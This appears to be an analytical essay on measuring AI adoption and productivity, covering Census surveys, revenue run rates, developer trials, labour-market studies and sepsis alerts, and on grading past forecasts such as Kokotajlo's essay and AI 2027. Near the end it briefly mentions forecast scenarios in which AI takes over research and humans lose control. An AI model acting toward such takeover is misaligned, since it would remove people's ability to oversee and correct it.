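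The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The survey now asks businesses whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in the first results. The share answering "yes" fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, but it rose from 27.2% to 28.1% among businesses that gave a definite answer, because "no" fell further, from 65.8% to 61.9%. Two weeks later, 25.0% of all businesses answered "yes". The new name seems the obvious explanation for the confusion, though nobody has shown that it was the cause.

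The survey also shows that adoption varies widely by industry. In spring 2026, 39.7% of businesses in the information sector used AI, compared with about 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In early October, 27.6% of businesses in health care and social assistance used it, slightly more than businesses in general. This is weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted slow adoption for risky decisions such as diagnosis, because a clinic that uses AI to write its appointment reminders also counts as a user.

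### What the money shows

Unlike surveys, spending records don't rely on people to remember or guess. Ramp's index counts the firms that pay an AI company. But it misses employees' use of free tools and of AI features built into other software, and it counts a firm with one $20 subscription the same as one that spends millions.

*The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Only 37% of companies reported any effect on profit. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it has a reason to find that adoption is growing. The profit result is harder to attribute to that interest.

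The AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than any survey measure. OpenAI's annualized revenue was more than $20 billion in 2025. Axios reported in September 2026 that it was almost $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Anthropic's was more than $65 billion at the end of July 2026, according to Reuters (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026).

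These numbers need a lot of caution. Both reports rely on unnamed sources. Only seven weeks before the Axios story, another report had put OpenAI's figure at just over $40 billion. Sales are unlikely to have risen by nearly three-quarters in that time, so that report and Axios may have counted different things. The numbers are also run rates, which usually take a recent month's revenue and multiply it by 12. If a company sells $2 billion of AI in January and its sales grow by 10% a month, its run rate in December is about $68 billion, but it has sold only about $43 billion during the year.

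Even if the true figures are much lower, revenue has clearly multiplied while the share of people using AI at work has hardly moved. Both can be true if existing customers are buying much more. A software company that replaces its programmers' chatbot with agents running all day may spend 50 times as much without adding to the number of adopters. This is one reason people inside AI companies and people who read government surveys get such different impressions.

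### What people do with AI

The AI companies have the most detailed records of use. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI and two universities studied more than a million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had an AI model sort the messages into categories instead of reading them themselves. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by July 2025, and OpenAI reported more than 900 million in February 2026. These figures include anyone who sent at least one message in a week.

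Nearly 80% of the ChatGPT conversations were for practical guidance (such as tutoring or a fitness plan), looking for information, or writing. Writing was the most common use at work, making up about 40% of work messages. About two-thirds of all writing requests were to edit or translate the user's own text. Only about 4% of messages were about programming, and about 2% were about relationships or personal reflection. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year.

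That last figure doesn't show that work use shrank, because the total number of messages grew several times over. The study also left out business plans, so it missed many people whose employers pay for ChatGPT.

Anthropic publishes a similar series, the Anthropic Economic Index. For its January 2026 report, the company sampled a million conversations with its Claude chatbot and another million exchanges in which customers' software called the model. It matched each one to the nearest task in O*NET, the American government's catalogue of what each occupation involves. Computing and mathematical tasks made up about a third of the chatbot conversations and nearly half of the software traffic. People worked with Claude in 52% of the chatbot conversations, for instance by revising a draft together, and handed over the task in 45%.

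Programming accounts for one message in 25 on ChatGPT but perhaps one conversation in three on Claude, mostly because the two products have different customers. Neither figure describes AI use in general. OpenAI and Anthropic also benefit if the public sees AI as useful to everyone and a threat to few jobs. They choose the categories, and outsiders can't check the model's sorting against the conversations themselves.

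It is also difficult to infer from conversations which workers use AI. If a programmer sends 200 messages a day and nine nurses send one each, 96% of the messages are about code, although 90% of the users are nurses. The categories can mislead too. Bick and colleagues found that studies of chat logs tend to put conversations into generic activities that occur in many occupations. In an example from their paper reported by Computertrends, about 15% of conversations in OpenAI's data involve editing text, but only 2.4% of workers have jobs for which O*NET lists that task. Deming co-wrote both that paper and the ChatGPT study.

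Surveys of workers and firms support this picture of everyday use. In the Census data reported by CBS News, the most common uses at work were searching for information or technical help, at 37%, and writing and generating ideas, at 32% each. Among firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI, 66% used it only to help with tasks people were already doing. Most used it in three or fewer business functions, usually including sales and marketing.

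### Faster than the personal computer?

The best-known argument that AI is spreading unusually fast comes from "The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI", by Bick, Blandin and Deming. They found that 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the release of ChatGPT, the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20% three years after IBM released its first model in 1981. The tracker now compares only use at work, where generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that computers took.

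Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that this leaves out how many hours people use each technology and how much each costs. They think it is "quite possible" that generative AI has spread much more slowly than the personal computer did.

The essay's point about hours could well be right. If a fifth of workers used personal computers after three years, they would have needed to average about 27% of the working day on them, a little over two hours, to match the 5.3% of work hours that AI takes up now. That sounds ordinary for a bookkeeper with a spreadsheet or a secretary with a word processor, but it is a guess about the 1980s, and the essay gives no figures for hours of computer use.

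IBM's computer cost more than $1,500 in 1981, while anyone can try ChatGPT for free, so signing up for ChatGPT is a much weaker sign that a person values it than buying the computer was. But low cost also makes AI spread faster, so a forecaster shouldn't correct for it as if it were an error in the data.

Both sides can be right, because people have tried generative AI faster than they tried the personal computer but may have rearranged less of their work around it. How much they have rearranged their work matters more for predicting what offices will be like in 2030.

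### A forecast from the Census figures

Suppose a forecaster in the summer of 2026 wanted to know when half of American businesses would use AI. She could draw a logistic curve through two rounded figures, about 18% for November 2025 and 22% for July 2026. If every business eventually uses AI, the curve reaches 50% in late 2029. If use levels off at 60%, the curve reaches 50% in about spring 2031, and if use levels off at 40%, it never reaches 50%.

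She can now redo this with the exact readings of 17.3% for 16 November 2025 and 24.6% for 4 October 2026, the last before the Bureau introduced "Super Intelligence". On a logistic curve with ceiling *K*, the quantity ln(share ÷ (*K* − share)) rises by the same amount, *b*, every year. With a ceiling of 100%, it has risen by:

ln(0.246 ÷ 0.754) − ln(0.173 ÷ 0.827) ≈ 0.44

That took 0.88 years, so *b* is about 0.50. The quantity is zero when the share is 50%, and it now stands at −1.12. It needs another 1.12 ÷ 0.50 ≈ 2.2 years, which brings her to December 2028. The same sum for the other ceilings gives:

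| Ceiling | October 2027 | October 2028 | Reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31% | 36% | Never |
| 60% | 34% | 42% | December 2029 |
| 100% | 35% | 47% | December 2028 |

The newer figures have brought both dates forward by about a year, partly because of rounding and partly because growth was faster. Use rose by 4.2 points in the 34 weeks to 12 July and by another 3.1 in the next 12 weeks. If she fits the curve with a 100% ceiling to those last 12 weeks alone, it reaches 50% in March 2028. But individual readings are noisy, and one in early 2026 was 1.4 points below the previous one.

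These two data points can't show which ceiling is right. Another year of data may not help much either, because the three forecasts for October 2027 are within four percentage points of each other. The forecasts for October 2028 are 11 points apart, so data from that month should be more useful if the Bureau hasn't changed its question.

Other evidence suggests that a 40% ceiling is too low. About 41% of large companies already use AI, and last winter the rate was between 50% and 60% among very large companies in information, finance and professional services. Small businesses will largely determine the overall rate because there are so many of them, and 23% of those with one to four employees already use AI. A hairdresser who asks a chatbot to write an advertisement counts as a user. The ceiling can also rise as a product improves, as it did for hybrid corn.

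To forecast the next few months, she could ask businesses what they plan to do. In 2023 they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper reported by TechInformed. By late 2025 their forecasts were close. Just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

The experts expect generative AI to assist 18% of American work hours in 2030, up from roughly 5.3% now. To reach that share in four years, hours of use would have to grow by about 36% a year. The estimate for August 2024 was between 0.5% and 3.5%, which implies growth since then of at least 23% a year, and more than 200% if the lowest figure was right. If hours of use kept growing at 23% a year, AI would assist about 12% of work hours in 2030. The experts' forecast requires faster growth than that, while a forecast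 of 9% would require growth to slow down.

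## What changes when AI is put to work?

Hours of use are a poor measure of AI's effect, because an hour with a chatbot can save a worker a day or be wasted. Researchers instead run uplift studies, which compare people's work with and without AI. The best evidence comes from software, where AI is strong and computers record nearly everything people produce. Researchers have measured individual programming tasks, the output of a whole company and the software released to the public. They have found some large gains, but much of the gain is lost before it reaches customers.

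### Sixteen programmers and a coin flip

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, for METR, 2025) reports an experiment with 16 programmers who contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. On average they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. Programmers who could use AI mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running the Claude models of early 2025.

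Earlier field studies counted lines of code or changes submitted. AI can raise both without anyone getting more done, for example by writing longer code that does the same thing. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the list of tasks before random assignment and measuring how long each task took.

The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, while the programmer believed AI had saved about 30 minutes. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

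The researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to see how the programmers spent their time. With AI, the programmers spent less of it writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew a great deal about their projects that nobody had written down, so the AI couldn't use it. Becker and colleagues warn that these conditions don't apply to much other programming, and that AI might help a lot on a small new project. In an earlier laboratory experiment, programmers with AI finished 56% faster, but their task was to write a very basic web server, and the AI's training data probably included many examples.

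Sixteen people are too few to show how much AI helps programmers in general. The result matters more as a warning about surveys, because these were experienced professionals judging their own work, and they still got the direction of the effect wrong.

METR (2026) started a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. It included ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Over more than 800 tasks, AI cut the time by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones, though both estimates are consistent with no effect. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

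Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take 20 hours by hand. AI would save 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two, or 26% overall. If she keeps those two out of METR's experiment because she doesn't want to do them by hand, METR measures a saving of 10%.

Other programmers refused to take part, though METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably contributed. Some who ran several AI agents at once couldn't say how long any one task had taken. METR is now redesigning the experiment. Its method depends on people being willing to work without AI, so AI's usefulness gets harder to measure as it increases.

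Surveys avoid that problem but bring back the first one. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and company founders. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question about value. The two can differ because people use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before. A researcher might build an interactive chart in ten minutes instead of a day, but without AI she would have skipped it.

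Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed gains of ten times or more. METR could see the public work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

### Why a tenfold speed-up may not even double output

An accurate measure of the time AI saves on one task still doesn't reveal how much faster the whole job goes. That depends on how much of the job the task makes up. Suppose AI affects a share *p* of the work, measured by the time it used to take, and makes that share *s* times as fast. If the whole job used to take one day, the unaffected part still takes 1 − *p* of a day, and the rest now takes *p*/*s*. So:

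overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI makes half of a one-day job go ten times as fast, the job takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of a day, and the overall speed-up is about 1.8. If AI did that half instantly, the speed-up would still be only 2. Computer engineers use this formula, known as Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up one part of it.

| Share of work affected | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instantly |
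|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 |

The formula helps to interpret large reported speedups. METR (2026) also analysed records of how seven of its technical staff used Claude Code, an AI agent for programming, in January 2026. It saved them time by a factor of 1.5 to 13 on the tasks they used it for, which METR calls a soft upper bound on the true gain. If the person with the factor of 13 used it for work that once filled 30% of her week, she was only about 1.4 times as fast overall.

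The bottom rows of the table show why people who accept the same studies can still make very different forecasts. Narayanan's "sandwich" puts the ceiling for an engineer at one and a half times her old output. If AI does 90% of a job, the ceiling is ten times the old output. If it does 99%, the ceiling is a hundred times, so most of the gain lies in the last few tasks that people still do. *AI 2027* forecasts that AI will take over those tasks in AI research too.

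The formula also assumes that the amount of unaffected work stays the same. If AI produces twice as much code and a colleague has to read all of it, she has more work to do.

### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to double their output with AI within twelve months. He measured output by the number of pull requests each engineer got accepted per month. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check before they add it to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

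He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after she started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI hadn't changed. Simply comparing AI users with other developers would have been misleading, because the early users were already far more productive.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The researchers' main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, after allowing for changes that affected everyone at the company. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came gradually as she used it more.

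The true effect could be much smaller. Two stricter methods, which compared new users only with developers who hadn't started yet, gave average gains from adoption of about 14% and 18%, and neither result was clearly different from zero. He and his colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. That is reasonable, but developers chose how heavily to use AI, and those with more to build may have used it more.

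The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers apparently weren't splitting changes into smaller ones to reach a numerical target. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Adoption raised output by 44% in newer parts of the code, but by only an estimated 12% in parts from before 2022, where the true effect could be zero. This fits METR's first trial, in which experienced developers gained nothing on large, old projects.

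The extra code created more work for reviewers. Pull requests tripled, but the number of developers reviewing them rose by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company coped mainly by having AI review the code as well. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People also approved more changes without writing a comment.

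In terms of the formula, the company was limited by the part of the job that AI hadn't sped up, then gave much of that part to AI within a year. This suggests that today's bottlenecks may not be permanent. It is less clear whether the product got worse. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before, but that measure can miss bugs that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain.

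The company was also close to ideal for AI because it sold software, wanted to use AI and put no limit on what its developers could spend on it. Over nine months, its average monthly Claude Code bill rose from $42 to $856 per developer. The researchers think other companies should treat their results as an upper bound.

### Far more code, slightly more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed work past the pull request toward the finished product, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The data showed when each developer first used each of three generations of AI tool: autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines; agents that work alongside the programmer; and agents that work on their own. They matched each new user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year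 earlier, because a match from the same year might have been using AI privately.

Developers who had adopted all three generations wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits, or saved sets of changes, which is the often-quoted 180% rise in coding activity. They worked on 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases, the numbered versions that users can install.

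Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a production model in which people's effort at each later stage has to keep up with what AI produces at the earlier one. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. This number measures how easily more of one thing makes up for a shortage of another. For petrol and tyres it is practically zero, because no amount of petrol replaces a tyre. To see what 0.25 means, take a single stage in which code and human effort count equally and both start at 1:

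output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of code doubles but reviewing and testing stay the same, output rises by 21%. Even with unlimited code, it rises by only 26%. The bottleneck formula allows output to double when AI does half the work instantly, because it assumes that the programmer spends the time she saves on the other half. Here nobody does that, so most of the extra code piles up.

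The researchers also counted new apps in four online stores. From mid-2025, developers released new apps much faster on Apple's App Store and in Google's store for Chrome, but the rate changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four stores. The apps may have been poor, or good ones may take a while to find an audience, and the researchers couldn't tell which from these data. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which doesn't need to find customers.

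Other researchers have found much smaller effects on coding itself. *Who is using AI to code?* (*Science*, 2026) used a program to detect AI-written functions in code that 160,097 developers had posted online. It attributed 29% of Python functions from the United States to AI and estimated that AI had raised developers' quarterly output by 3.6%. Demirer and colleagues studied people who had taken up particular tools, whereas many of the developers in the *Science* sample probably used AI very little. That may explain much of the gap, but a forecaster shouldn't treat the 180% figure as settled.

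### Jobs in Denmark and America

If AI changes how much people produce, it should eventually change how many people employers hire and what they pay. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, looked for these effects in Denmark, where they could link survey answers to official records of each person's earnings and hours. In late 2024, 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered their survey. Each worked in one of 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, such as accounting, teaching and software development.

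The researchers compared how earnings and hours had changed since before ChatGPT came out for people who used chatbots and people who didn't. By December 2024, two years after its launch, the average effect on both was close to zero, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 2%. They also found no effect among people who used a chatbot every day, or in workplaces that encouraged chatbot use.

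The work itself had changed more. Where employers encouraged chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks because of them, such as checking what AI had written. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but too few switched to change average earnings. Humlum and Vestergaard compare this with the dip in the productivity J-curve.

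The best-known American study looks more alarming. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, a company that runs other firms' payrolls, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the others.

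The gap had been 15% a year earlier. It comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and experienced workers show no similar gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign that AI had destroyed jobs across the economy. Total employment at these firms rose by 6%, and even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, it rose by 4%.

They describe the gap but don't claim to have shown that AI caused it. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates instead. Higher rates make companies more cautious about hiring, and software firms may have cut back the most. But the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked.

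Remote work, rather than AI, could explain why only young workers are affected. Jobs that a language model can help with are mostly done at a computer, so people can often do them from home, and an employer may hire fewer beginners if nobody is in the office to train them. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap remains after they adjust for how much people in each occupation work remotely. They also found that young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people have AI do tasks for them, and stayed flat or rose where people use it to help with tasks. Remote work doesn't obviously explain that difference.

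Adjusting for how much education each occupation requires also shrinks the gap, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data. Exposed and less exposed occupations diverged at times before ChatGPT existed, especially around the pandemic.

The Danish study offers a further test, because Humlum and Vestergaard could see which workplaces had adopted chatbots. Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but it fell just as much at workplaces that didn't encourage chatbots as at those that did. This weakens the case that AI caused the decline but doesn't rule it out, because AI can reduce employment at companies that don't use it. If an accounting firm with AI wins clients from one without, the second firm stops hiring trainees. Other employers may hire less because they expect to need fewer people soon. The Danish records also end in December 2024,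 before AI agents were widely used.

The evidence that AI has reduced hiring of young people is therefore suggestive, but much weaker than the evidence against large job losses among everyone else. To predict what offices will look like in 2030, forecasters should watch who gets hired, because total employment could stay high for years even as firms stop training beginners.

### What sepsis alarms do in a hospital

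Payroll records show whether jobs changed, but they rarely show why a tool had no effect. Researchers can learn why by following one tool closely. For example, outside researchers tested Epic's sepsis alarm on patients it hadn't been built for, a check known as external validation, and found that it missed two-thirds of cases.

Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published that test in 2021. They examined 38,455 hospital stays, and the patient had sepsis in 7% of them. Epic had reported that its tool would give a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it at least 76% of the time. In Michigan it did so 63% of the time, while random guessing would do so 50% of the time. The tool raised an alarm in 18% of stays, and only about one in eight of those alarms was right.

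Of the study's 2,552 patients with sepsis, the tool flagged only 183 to whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time. Those were the only patients it could have helped, since doctors had either already treated the others or received no warning about them. Even a much more accurate tool would have changed little if it mostly flagged patients whom doctors were already treating.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied a different tool, Sepsis Watch, at Duke University Hospital before doctors started using it. For *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (2018), she spent about 20 hours interviewing its developers, doctors and managers and about 15 hours observing hospital wards. The developers had trained their model on more than 50,000 admissions, but getting it into the hospital was harder than building it. They couldn't run it inside Epic's record system during the pilot, and connecting it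 to the hospital's other computers caused further delays.

The staff had also learned to distrust alarms, and nurses had dismissed 63% of the alerts from an earlier warning system. Managers wanted statistics showing that the new tool worked, but doctors and nurses were more convinced by going through individual cases, where they could recognise mistakes they might have made themselves. The team involved nurses, doctors and the IT department from the start, and promised only to manage sepsis better, not to reduce deaths. A forecaster could not have learned any of this from an accuracy score. But Elish studied one hospital with an unusually careful team, so her work is better for finding obstacles than for estimating how common they are.

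In a later study of Sepsis Watch, Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins described how the hospital had nurses monitor the scores and phone doctors in the emergency department. The nurses had to work out for themselves when to call and how to warn a doctor without seeming to give orders. The tool depended on that work, which nobody had included in its design.

Sepsis prediction has improved since. In 2022 Epic revised its tool to rely less on doctors' antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records before using it. A study that year examined a different tool at five hospitals connected with Johns Hopkins University. Among patients with sepsis whom the tool flagged, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed the alert within three hours. A 2024 study found that the death rate from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after emergency departments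 at the University of California San Diego introduced another tool. Neither study was a randomised trial, and staff who respond quickly to alerts may give better care in other ways. Still, a forecaster who had relied on the Michigan result alone to judge AI's usefulness in sepsis care would have been too pessimistic.

### Old tools in new studies

Epic's tool was already several years old when Wong and colleagues published their results, and Epic replaced it the following year. The same thing happens faster with language models:

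| Study | Last data | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | June 2025 | July 2025 | 1 month |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | June 2026 | August 2026 | 2 months |
| He and colleagues | April 2026 | July 2026 | 3 months |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | December 2024 | March 2026 | 15 months |
| Wong and colleagues | October 2019 | June 2021 | 20 months |

*AI 2027* estimated that the length of coding task AI can complete doubles every four and a half months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in 15 months. The Danish study is therefore a careful account of how early chatbots affected earnings, but it provides very little evidence about agents. Even when a study is published quickly, people go on quoting its results after they are out of date. They still cite METR's finding of a 19% slowdown, although METR now thinks AI probably speeds up the same kind of programmer.

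Delays also distort comparisons between studies. METR points out that most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys in 2025 or later. When the surveys report larger gains, people may be exaggerating, or the tools may have improved in between. METR knows of only one study that measured both reported and actual gains for the same people, its own 2025 trial, where the exaggeration was about 40 percentage points.

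Faster publication would help. Sarma and colleagues argue that yearly assessments will be too slow if AI with transformative abilities arrives in the late 2020s, and they want forecasters to follow many indicators continuously. Payroll and software records are well suited to this because companies already collect them. Randomised trials are the best way to tell whether AI caused a change, but they are poorly suited to continuous tracking.

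Findings about *s*, the speed of the work AI does, can go out of date the day a new model comes out. Findings about *p*, the share of the work AI affects, tend to last longer, because *p* usually changes when people reorganise. Even at the software company, which handed over much of its reviewing to AI, that took months.

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to make 40% of office work three times as fast by 2030. Office work as a whole would then be about 1.4 times as fast. If better models made that 40% ten times as fast, the overall figure would rise to only 1.6. If firms instead found ways to use AI for 80% of the work, still at three times the speed, it would rise to 2.1. The forecaster would therefore learn more from a study of which steps people still do themselves, and why, than from another measurement of how fast the newest model does the rest.

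## How accurate has each kind of forecast been?

Enough time has passed to check some of these forecasts. Scenario writers have made more checkable claims than people who forecast from everyday deployment, because a dated story contains dozens of them. Lifland told AXRP that his team faced a trade-off between vague statements, which are more likely to come true, and specific ones, which are more useful. To compare forecasters fairly, we therefore have to consider how specific their claims were as well as how often they were right. It also helps to score predictions about capability, deployment and social effects separately, because a forecaster can be good at one and poor at another.

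### Kokotajlo's 2021 essay

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* for a workshop in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He wrote a history of 2022, then continued it one year at a time, and he expected reality to diverge from it quickly. These are some of his main predictions:

| Kind | Prediction | Year given | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Companies turn large language models into chatbots | 2022 | Right |
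| Capability | AI plays Diplomacy, a game of negotiation, as well as experts | 2025 | Happened in 2022 |
| Capability | Developers let models work longer before answering instead of making them bigger | 2025 | Largely right |
| Capability | AI assistants finally work for serious economic tasks | 2026 | Largely right |
| Deployment | Revenue covers training costs within about a year | 2023 | Right |
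| Deployment | Growth in chatbot use slows | 2024 | Wrong |
| Deployment | New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | Wrong |
| Deployment | Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots | 2026 | Right, if slightly low |
| Social effects | AI propaganda becomes a powerful force in politics | 2024–2026 | Apparently wrong |
| Social effects | The internet splits into political territories with separate software | 2026 | Wrong |

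In February 2025 a forum writer graded every prediction he could find for 2022 to 2024 in Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like". The yearly counts in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) add up to 35 predictions, of which 19 were right, nine were partly right or ambiguous, and seven were wrong. The share that were right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. He thought the technical predictions had done better than the social ones, and that Kokotajlo had been too cautious about AI capabilities.

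An outsider gave that grade, but it is rough. The grader spent about an hour on it, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who was already working with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*. Graders also disagree. This one counted the prediction that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024 among the most impressive. In her interview with Kokotajlo, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) said that developers had trained some bigger models that year, and Kokotajlo agreed.

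Kokotajlo conceded to Collier that he had "basically missed" on propaganda. He had expected political campaigns and governments to train AI to shift people's opinions, and liberals and conservatives to end up using separate email, social networks and news. His usual explanation is that powerful organisations were slower to use the technology for bad purposes than he feared, but he told her he was no longer sure of that. He also said he had extrapolated from 2021, when many technology companies seemed to lean left and to moderate content accordingly. Some of them later supported Donald Trump, which studying AI more closely wouldn't have helped him predict.

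He added that the effect might be as large as he predicted without anyone noticing, since the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. If so, nobody can tell whether his prediction was right.

Collier suggested that people who expect fast AI progress tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo agreed about chip factories but denied that it was a general habit. His story had no self-driving cars in 2023, and if anything he had underestimated how many people would use chatbots. His record supports him on software, which spread faster than he expected.

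The essay stops in 2026, which limits what we can conclude from its success. In a later comment, Kokotajlo said that his median date for transformative AI had been about 2029 when he wrote the essay, and that AI took over in his unfinished draft for 2027. He suspected that many readers who thought such AI was 20 years away had found the published part plausible without noticing where it was heading. So the essay is good evidence that he understood how chatbots would develop into agents, but much weaker evidence about whether agents will then take over AI research, because he never published that part and its date hasn't arrived.

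Selection also makes it harder to tell how much of the essay's accuracy was luck. If 20 people had written essays like this in 2021, each with a 5% chance of doing this well by luck, there would be about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one did, and people would now be discussing that one. But few people seem to have written anything as detailed, which makes luck a weaker explanation. Kokotajlo invited critics to produce a story of their own from 2021 that had done better. Narayanan and Kapoor have no comparable forecast.

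### *AI 2027* after its first year

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the group's AI 2027 scenario with events up to the end of 2025. It calculates a pace for each quantitative prediction, where 1 means the quantity is changing as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. It estimates the overall pace at about 0.65.

Accuracy varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that the best AI score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. But OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of in June, the predicted month.

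The length of coding task that AI could complete was growing 1.04 times as fast as a central version of the team's forecasting model predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as their originally published curve, which contained an error. Both figures come from the same measurements, so how accurate the prediction looks depends on which curve is used.

The 65% also depends on how the team took the average. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives an average of 75% and a median of 84%. The team got a lower grade by averaging by category, so that computing power wouldn't dominate.

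The team used the result to adjust the rest of the scenario. The story begins in April 2025, and humans start to lose control of the pace of AI research 21 months later, at the start of 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become about 32, which moves that point to the end of 2027. The last stage, superintelligence, moves to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the team put the whole period between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

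The forecast did worst on the speed-up of AI research, which the rest of the story depends on. Newman noticed that the speed-up had moved at only 17% of the predicted pace, and argued that it was the most important part of the forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments on Second Thoughts that the 17% was misleading, because most of their error was in the starting point.

As an invented example, suppose they had believed in April 2025 that AI was making research 25% faster, predicted 55% by the following February, and later learned that the true figures were 5% and 30%. The speed-up grew by 25 percentage points, close to the predicted 30. But measured from their original estimate of 25%, it grew by only 5 points, or 17% of the predicted growth. Their defence is reasonable as an account of the trend, but it is less reassuring about their ability to measure the speed-up, since they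 had got its starting value badly wrong.

The grades have risen since. In the same exchange, in spring 2026, Lifland said revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and valuations, which he had graded at 44% of the predicted pace, were now about on trend. The scenario had the leading company earning $55 billion a year by the end of 2026. If the Axios report about OpenAI is right, that has already happened. The scenario also valued the leading company at $2.5 trillion in 2026, whereas Bloomberg reported in September that OpenAI was raising money at about $1.4 trillion. If METR's estimate that research progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled holds up, it would be close to the scenario's figure of 1.9 for the end of 2026.

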